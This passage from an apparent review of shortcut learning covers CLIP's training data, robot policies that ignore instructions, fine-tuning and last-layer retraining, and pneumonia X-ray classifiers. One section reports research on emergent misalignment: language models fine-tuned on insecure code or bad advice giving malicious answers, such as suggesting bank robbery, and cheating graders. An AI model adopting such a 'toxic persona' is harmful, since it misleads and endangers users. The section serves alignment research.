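CLIP's accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when its training data contained no renditions. Every row used the same number of training pictures, so dataset size does not explain the loss. The random selection also contained many ambiguous pictures that the photograph set lacked, but those cannot explain the results in the second and third rows, where only renditions replaced photographs. On most rendition tests, training on photographs alone consistently gave around 0.4 times the accuracy of training on random selections, with dataset sizes from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

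In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, the CLIP model trained on photographs did about as badly on renditions as models trained on ImageNet, so CLIP's robustness to drawings came largely from the drawings in its training data. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the training distribution matters most, but it changes the explanation, because a broad distribution helped mainly by including the kinds of pictures in the test.

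CLIP still learned something about drawings from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance in tests with hundreds of classes. When the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, they needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions if the set of photographs was large. The features CLIP learned from photographs apparently made drawings easier to learn, even if they were not enough to recognise drawings well.

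There is less evidence that drawings improved the features CLIP used for photographs. Replacing photographs with renditions slightly lowered average accuracy on the photograph tests, and adding renditions without removing photographs raised it only marginally. Drawings have simple textures, so they might be expected to push a network towards shape and help it with photographs taken from odd angles. The network may instead have learned some separate features for each kind of picture, as a learner can do if it recognises where a picture comes from.

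CLIP trained only on photographs kept its full effective robustness on the changed sets of photographs, such as ObjectNet. It may have learned general features, or its training set may have already covered these changes, since people post many pictures of chairs lying on their side or kettles in odd places and nobody removed those. Testing this would require filters for viewpoint and background like the one for drawings. Another useful experiment would leave out one style of drawing at a time, for instance by training on photographs and paintings and testing on pencil sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treated all renditions as one group, so their results do not show whether CLIP can apply what it learns from one style to another.

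### Mixing sources

If coverage is the deciding factor, the performance of a mixture of sources should depend on what each source contributes. Consistent with this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who trained models on combinations of web collections and found that the effective robustness of a combination lay between the values for its sources. Mixing a worse source into a good one can therefore make a model less robust on a particular test, even though the combined collection covers more.

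Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed photographs with renditions. The table above also suggests that a moderate share of renditions brings most of the benefit. The randomly selected set contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, plus ambiguous pictures, and scored only slightly lower on renditions than a set with 23%. An equal mix of photographs and renditions was among the best for average accuracy on both, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the other best mixtures contain more photographs or more renditions.

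### Robot recordings from many laboratories

Collections of robot recordings are more divided than collections of web pictures, which overlap a good deal because millions of people photograph similar things in different ways. A generalist robot policy is a network that takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers train such policies on recordings from many laboratories, each with its own robots, cameras, rooms and tasks. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment (OXE), contains over a million recordings.

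Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that policies trained on this collection can ignore their instructions. In a simulated test, the researchers told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three instead tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from another part, apparently because the scene influenced their choice more than the instruction did.

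To see why, the researchers measured the make-up of 27 parts of OXE, which they call sub-datasets. They turned the first picture of each recording into a list of numbers with pretrained image networks and calculated

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lists for two recordings from the same sub-dataset and $t$ determines how close two recordings must be to count as similar. If all the pictures are alike, the score is 1, and it rises as they become more different. Every robot sub-dataset scored much lower than common image collections such as ImageNet, and even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude below them.

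The sub-datasets also had little in common, with only 165 of the collection's 182,158 distinct tasks occurring in more than one of them. Pooling such data produces a large collection that is still divided into small, separate groups. The camera's view can reveal which group a recording comes from, and so which tasks are likely.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Xing and colleagues express this with a factor $u$ that matters for the task, such as the object the robot should pick up, and a factor $v$ that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose two laboratories contribute sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no viewpoints, and that within each sub-dataset every object appears from every viewpoint in the same proportions. Viewpoint and object are then independent within each sub-dataset but correlated in the pooled data, because each viewpoint appears only with the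 objects from its own sub-dataset.

The strength of the link is the mutual information $I(u,v)$, the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other. In the pooled data, the viewpoint identifies which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is one bit of information when the two sub-datasets are equally likely. The factors are independent within each sub-dataset, so the viewpoint gives no further information about the other factor, and $I(u,v)=1$.

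The entropy $H$ measures variety. It is zero if there is only one value, one bit for two equally common values and two bits for four. The entropy of each factor in the pooled data is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus one bit for the difference between them. If $C$ is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, two for objects and two for viewpoints, then $H(u)+H(v)=C/2+2$. Dividing twice the mutual information by this sum gives the normalised mutual information:

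$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{C/2+2}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

The table applies this to sub-datasets with equally common objects and viewpoints. The last column shows how often a robot would choose the right object in training if it used only the viewpoint and ignored the instruction.

| Objects and viewpoints per sub-dataset | $C$ | Mutual information | Normalised | Right without the instruction |
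|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
| 2 of each | 4 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 of each | 8 | 1 bit | 0.33 | 25% |
| 16 of each | 16 | 1 bit | 0.20 | 6% |

If each laboratory contributes only one object and one viewpoint, the robot can choose the right object in training without reading the instruction. With more variety, ignoring the instruction causes more errors in training, which is probably why variety helps. But variety within each laboratory's data doesn't remove the shortcut, because the mutual information between viewpoint and object stays at one bit however many of each the laboratories add. The viewpoint still rules out half of all the objects, and the robot may keep using it that way. If someone then asks for an object from the other laboratory, the robot may instead pick up one it has seen from that viewpoint.

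### What overlap has to look like

Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the normalised mutual information for this case,

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-C_{\text{interleave}})}.$$

$C_{\text{interleave}}$ is the sum of four shares, one for each factor in each sub-dataset. Each share is the fraction of recordings in that sub-dataset whose value for that factor also occurs in the other sub-dataset. The sum ranges from 0, when no values overlap, to 4, when every value occurs in both. At 4 the limit is zero, which would mean no link at all, provided that the sub-datasets have some variety within them.

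This limit is too optimistic because it depends on which values the sub-datasets share, not on how often each value occurs. Suppose two laboratories each film a banana and a watermelon from the left and from the right, with fruit and camera position independent within each laboratory. In the first, 90% of the recordings show the banana and 90% come from the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10%. Every value occurs in both sub-datasets, so the formula gives a limit of zero. But in the pooled data, 41% of the recordings show the banana from the left, 41% show the watermelon from the right, and only 9% show each of the other two combinations. A robot that relied only on camera position would choose the correct fruit 82% of the time, and the mutual information between fruit and camera position is about 0.32 bits.

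The link vanishes if either factor has the same distribution in both sub-datasets. For example, if both laboratories use the banana and the watermelon in the same proportions, the viewpoint can't be used to predict the object, even if the laboratories have no viewpoint in common. Balancing one factor is therefore enough, and it is much easier than balancing all of them.

The amount of information also doesn't determine which factor a network will use. In OXE, the instructions of different sub-datasets are fairly similar to one another, while the pictures differ a lot. Xing and colleagues show for a simple linear model that, at the start of training, the weight on a factor grows in proportion to

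$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}y)(v-\mathbb{E}v)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct action. If the viewpoints of the two sub-datasets lie twice as far apart in the network's input, this quantity is about twice as large, so the network learns to use the viewpoint faster. This resembles Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour features that are easy to extract.

### Tests with a simulated arm

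Xing and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. The ten tasks differed in the bowl's starting position, which the instruction named. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and range of camera angles. After training, the researchers tested the robot with camera angles from one sub-dataset and bowl positions from the other. They measured how often the robot succeeded, and people watched the recordings and rated how clearly it followed the shortcut, from 0 to 1.

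The researchers trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which sees only pictures; MiniVLA, which also reads instructions; and $\pi_0$, which reads instructions too and had already been trained on large robot datasets. All three, including $\pi_0$ despite its earlier training, relied completely on the shortcut when each sub-dataset had little variety and the two were far apart. They relied on it less when the researchers widened the ranges of camera angles or moved those ranges closer together. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset also reduced this reliance in the two policies that read instructions, but not in Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no words to connect with the positions.

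As the data improved, the robots generally stopped using the shortcut before they began to succeed at the task. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a robot is still using the shortcut, which is why the separate ratings are useful.

These experiments show that the make-up of the data can cause or prevent the shortcut, but not how large the effect usually is. The researchers chose camera angles near the point where behaviour changed, and used different settings for the three policies. One comparison widened both ranges of angles around fixed centres, which also brought the edges of the ranges closer together, so it changed variety and distance at the same time.

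### When more viewpoints made things worse

In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success rate on swapped combinations fell to zero, although the researchers tested it on the same positions and viewpoints as before.

The reason is that the viewpoint now gave more information about the task. If each of the two original viewpoints covered five tasks, knowing the viewpoint narrowed ten tasks to five, which is one bit of information, and the robot still needed the instruction or the bowl's position to choose among them. With ten viewpoints, the viewpoint alone determined the task, which is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The data was more varied by a simple count of viewpoints, but the added variety depended entirely on the task.

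The same thing can happen by accident in a laboratory. In one part of OXE, recorded in Berkeley, people moved about and changed the background over time while the robot's tasks also changed, so the background came to indicate the task. In another part, the lighting sometimes changed without anyone planning it, but the changes were unrelated to the task, so Xing and colleagues do not expect a shortcut there.

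### A third object seen from both cameras

The researchers also tested a real robot arm with two cameras. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the robot put a bag of tissues on a plate. In another 20 filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table each time. The researchers fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on these demonstrations, then asked it to move each bag using the view from the other camera.

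They tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image model to generate each original demonstration as it would look from the other camera.

| Training data | Shortcut rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object from both viewpoints added | 0 | 0.75 |
| Generated views from the other camera added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

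Each condition had ten trials. If the rates combine the two swapped pairings, the original robot succeeded in 4 of 20 trials and the one trained with the third object succeeded in 15 of 20. The test was small and used only one arm, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

The third object helped a surprising amount, given that the tissues still appeared only on the left camera and the snack bag only on the right. If there were as many new demonstrations as old ones, the viewpoint would still carry half a bit of information about the object. But the robot now had to choose between two objects from either viewpoint, so it had to use the instruction. The instruction is the core feature here and, like the coin in CoinRun, it is always right, so a robot that follows it gains nothing more from the viewpoint.

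The third object added both overlap and variety, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A useful comparison would add two new objects, one for each camera. The robot would still need the instruction in training, but the cameras would share no object. Xing and colleagues also do not report a run with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original kind, though those probably would not have taught the robot to tell the instructions apart.

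Generated views come closer to removing the link because they show both original objects from both viewpoints, but they helped less, perhaps because generated pictures contain errors. In a separate test, the researchers cut objects out of pictures and pasted them into other scenes. This lowered the shortcut rating from 0.8 to 0.25 for the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulation. The researchers have not tried these methods on a collection as large as OXE or identified which shortcuts the policies trained on all of OXE use.

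For new recordings, Xing and colleagues recommend keeping unimportant factors fixed and varying the important ones independently of one another. They note that the developers of recent policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE in favour of more controlled data, although those policies differ from earlier ones in other ways too. Fixing a factor also limits what the robot can learn. If every demonstration comes from the same camera position, the robot cannot use the viewpoint to guess the task, but it also cannot learn what the task looks like from other positions.

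## Narrow fine-tuning of broadly trained models

Developers often pretrain a model on broad data and then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific set. The real robot arm in the previous section came to rely on the camera's viewpoint after such fine-tuning, even though its policy had already trained on large datasets. Fine-tuning might damage the features a model learned from broad data, or it might leave them intact and change only how much each one affects the output. If a feature is still intact, the model may need very little new data to start using it again.

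### How fine-tuning distorts features

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor (every layer except the last) and a head (the last layer), which weights the features to produce the label. Full fine-tuning changes both parts, while linear probing freezes the extractor and trains only a new head.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer, on ten datasets. They started from networks with good pretrained features, such as CLIP. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on average on new images from the fine-tuning distribution (85% against 83%), but less accurate on images from a changed distribution (59% against 66%).

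A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained feature adds up the evidence for a cow from daytime pictures, $x_1$, and from night pictures, $x_2$, and the right output is $2x_1+2x_2$. The model computes

$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$ and the new head starts at $v=0$. All the fine-tuning pictures come from daytime, so $x_2$ is always zero.

Linear probing raises $v$ to 2, which also gives the right output at night. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together but never changes $b_2$, because its input is zero, so it gets no gradient. If the steps are small, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow by equal amounts, so training ends where $vb_1=2$ and $b_1^2-v^2=1$, which gives $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. Daytime outputs are then correct, but the output for a night picture is about $1.25x_2$ instead of $2x_2$. Because fine-tuning has rescaled only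 one part of the feature, no single head weight gives correct outputs for both day and night.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the pretrained features are good and that the test data vary in directions missing from the fine-tuning data. In their theory, stopping early does not help, but training the head first and then the whole network does, because a good head leaves little error for the later training to correct. In the ten experiments, this two-step method was about 1 percentage point more accurate than full fine-tuning on the familiar distribution and 10 points more accurate on the changed one, and it altered the features 10 to 100 times less. Full fine-tuning could still beat linear probing on changed data when the pretrained features were poorer or the two distributions were very similar.

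### Retraining only the last layer

Fine-tuning can also preserve a useful feature but give it too little weight in the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset that differed in how often the background matched the type of bird, then tested it on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group.

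| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row never saw a land bird on water or a water bird on land during fine-tuning, and it did badly on such pictures. Without a background to mislead it, however, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. So it had features for the bird but gave the background more weight.

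ImageNet pretraining may have supplied those features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks without it. Each picture had a simple cue in its top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder core feature in its bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier could still tell coats from dresses quite accurately using the last convolutional layer. It had much less success with cars and trucks, which are harder to learn next to a digit. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training pictures, the classifier could also tell cars from trucks easily. A few counterexamples can be enough for a network to learn a core feature, even when its answers do not yet depend on it.

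Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, discards the head of an ordinarily trained network and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. They train the head ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights. They also penalize the size of the weights, which tends to remove unneeded features. The table shows the effect on two image datasets and two text datasets.

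| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results roughly matched those of the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on most pictures. The gain on CelebA might look smaller in other studies, since Puli and colleagues' ordinary models already scored 72.8% on the worst group.

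A new head can only reweight features that the network already has. Retraining the head of an ImageNet network on Stylized-ImageNet raised its share of shape choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training a whole network on those images did. A new head can also undo an earlier preference, as when the frozen network with usable shape features switched to a better cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Someone must also know the shortcut to build the balanced set that the method requires.

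### Insecure code and malicious answers

In these image experiments, narrow data made a model depend on something that works only in narrow circumstances, but fine-tuning a language model on narrow data can change its behavior broadly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it.

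*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked out afterwards for interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and showed that it did not depend on code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers for each, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. Training on wrong advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. For instance, when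 asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training and found about as much misalignment, so the effect does not require a safety-trained model. They also trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It too became misaligned, although it received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to imitate.

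### A broad feature from narrow data

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could fit the data by learning to write insecure code or by learning to act like someone who means harm. Both produce the same answers in training, just as shape and background can both be used to identify cows when every cow in the training images stands on grass. But acting like a malicious person is the broader of the two, and is a concept people easily recognise.

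Wang and colleagues looked for such a concept inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis had used to break a classifier's activity into separate features, on activity from the model's middle layer. Out of 2.1 million features, they listed the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. To test whether a feature caused misalignment, they added its direction to the original model's activity or subtracted it from a misaligned model's. Ten features controlled the behaviour particularly strongly in both tests, and the most effective was one they labelled a "toxic persona". A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

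The features involved in emergent misalignment seem to come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been harmless. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Other features become less active during such fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of them can realign a misaligned model, though suppressing many of these in the original model does little to misalign it.

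Narrow data may not always lead to odd, narrow features. Pretraining on many stories can make a general feature such as "villain" easy to use, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may then make that feature more active instead of creating a new one. Here, availability in Hermann and colleagues' sense would favour a human concept over a peculiar pattern. The outcome can still be undesirable when the feature is recognisable, and in this case the developers would have preferred the narrower rule.

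Fine-tuning on harmless answers can also cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some misalignment. Popular tastes had no such effect. Generalisation from evil examples does not easily explain this result, unless the model had learned to associate unpopular tastes with unpleasant characters.

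### Whether the broad solution is easier

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that fine-tuning induces broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training task. A related test in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim. The researchers varied the learning schedule to steer training towards other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This search could have missed a solution that exists, so the result is stronger evidence about what training tends to find than about what is possible.

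Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that models learn the narrow skill first and change more broadly with further training. They saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last copy without a statistically significant loss of alignment, compared with a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93% or more by step 8 of 40 in both of its runs. However, the test could have missed a small loss of alignment earlier in training.

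This order was specific to code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and every copy that had learned at least 90% of the task showed some misalignment. Their test questions were about harm and safety, which medical advice already involves.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between the narrow and the broad effect. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured the share of unsafe answers in that field, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two followed

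$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical figure rose to 84%, the other would rise to 31%.

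For a given pair of fields, all five models followed approximately the same line when training updated every layer. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the broad effect by weakening the narrow one. That seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's success with early stopping, but Mukherjee and colleagues trained on advice, where early stopping had also failed to separate the broad and narrow effects. When the researchers used the line to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, the predictions were less accurate for unsafe advice (median $R^2$ of 0.67) than for excessive flattery (0.94).

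The choice of which layers to train made more difference. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope $\beta$ than updating only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. In the example above, halving the slope would reduce unsafe answers about home repairs from 31% to 23% while leaving the medical figure at 84%. Updating only the last three layers, like linear probing, leaves most of the network unchanged from pretraining. Flattery spread to other fields almost completely whether the first or last three layers were updated.

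### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning does not change a model's character everywhere at once, although the word "persona" may suggest that it does. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and used it to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

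The form of the data also mattered. Bad medical advice had less effect when Li and colleagues rewrote it as computer code. Across several datasets, data in code form caused about half as much misalignment as the same content in conversational form. This may partly explain why insecure code causes less misalignment than bad advice, since most test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

They also dispute that every misaligned model changes in the same internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

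Their comparison with a deliberately evil persona is less decisive. When they only instructed four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged just −0.08, but it was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. Fine-tuning could also amplify a villain feature mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, and then the distance account and the persona account would both be partly right.

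### Model size and failed replications

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but only five of the 12 open models they tested showed it in at least one training run. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code by having them complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, became more misaligned in both training runs. The other three did so in one run of two.

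Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, though most of this correlation comes from the models above 200 billion parameters. A model may need enough capacity or enough knowledge of characters to generalise in this way, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations. Small models were unaffected only when the training data was code. All 12 models became misaligned after training on medical advice, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread from one field to others in models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

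*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation between size and overall susceptibility in eight open models. Several of them have between 8 and 31 billion parameters, a range in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent effect of insecure code. Qwen3.8-27B showed a negligible overall change. The paper suggests that the usual fine-tuning method, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, may work less well on this model's partly different architecture, known as Mamba. Mamba models can still show the effect, as one of Mukherjee and colleagues' five models did. Coherence fell in all eight models, so some low scores may reflect damaged abilities more than misalignment.

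### Widening or relabelling the fine-tuning data

If narrow data fit several explanations, adding other examples should help rule some out. Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers into the wrong ones and found that broad misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers. They also found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model.

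Such quick recoveries may be an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time. Answer length had acted much like a shortcut. Wang and colleagues used different data, so this result does not refute theirs, but it shows that such tests need to control for answer length.

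Changing the prompts in the training data can change what a model learns, even if the answers stay the same. Tan and colleagues put a short instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before every training example and removed it for testing. This method, which they call inoculation prompting, greatly reduced misalignment after training on insecure code, answers that cheat a grader and unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

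A simpler experiment shows how selective the method is. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. If the instruction was about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. The two properties always appeared together in the answers, so the instruction separated them, as additional English examples would otherwise have done.

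Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. A model told to be evil is already likely to give harmful answers, so training does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. This resembles a classifier that uses the background shortcut only for pictures it recognises as coming from a particular camera. But the instruction must do more than identify the training data. One instruction about writing code for users was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention errors, and it did not reduce misalignment. The same reasoning may explain why Betley and colleagues found that insecure code has less effect when the user asks for it for educational purposes.

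Inoculation does not completely remove the broad behaviour. Some instructions at test time, including "You write insecure code", could still elicit misaligned answers, and Tan and colleagues could not fully explain why. The model can thus have a broad feature that it rarely uses under ordinary instructions, just as an image classifier can have features for a bird and still label the image based on its background.

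Making the training context more like ordinary use can have the opposite result. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* trained a model to answer as it would under its default instruction even when given a special one, such as an instruction to play a competitor.

The researchers then taught the model new behaviours under the special instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, in all nine conditions, these behaviours spread more widely than they did without the first step. Under the competitor instruction, a measure of how far cheating on tasks stayed confined to the training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

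## Observations of classifiers and datasets in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a shortcut or arranged the training data to create one. Whether shortcuts matter in practice depends on whether they also occur in classifiers and datasets that people build for other purposes. Medical imaging has some of the best-documented cases, because hospitals differ in their patients, machines and routines, and researchers can test a classifier at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

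### Pneumonia classifiers at other hospitals

The X-ray model that learned to recognise hospitals, mentioned at the start, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on X-rays from new patients.

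They measured performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training pictures | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
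|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The differences in performance between the training hospital and Indiana were too small to be reliable, since only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only there. The gain came from comparing patients across hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so in roughly three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives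 an AUC of 0.861.

Pooling the hospitals' data did not clearly harm the network's performance elsewhere. It scored higher in Indiana than the other two networks, though the margins of error overlap. But its combined test score of 0.931 poorly predicted how well it would do at a new hospital.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. They then divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal token in the corner was an especially strong cue, but covering it would have left many others.

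Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. A network could also tell whether a picture came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 pictures. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's pictures with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

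### Changing only how common the disease is

Observations like these can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut in realistic use, but not that narrow training data caused a drop in accuracy elsewhere, because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than those at NIH, and most of its pictures came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. Any of these differences could make a network do worse at another hospital, even if it used only the lungs.

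Zech and colleagues therefore added an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
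| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

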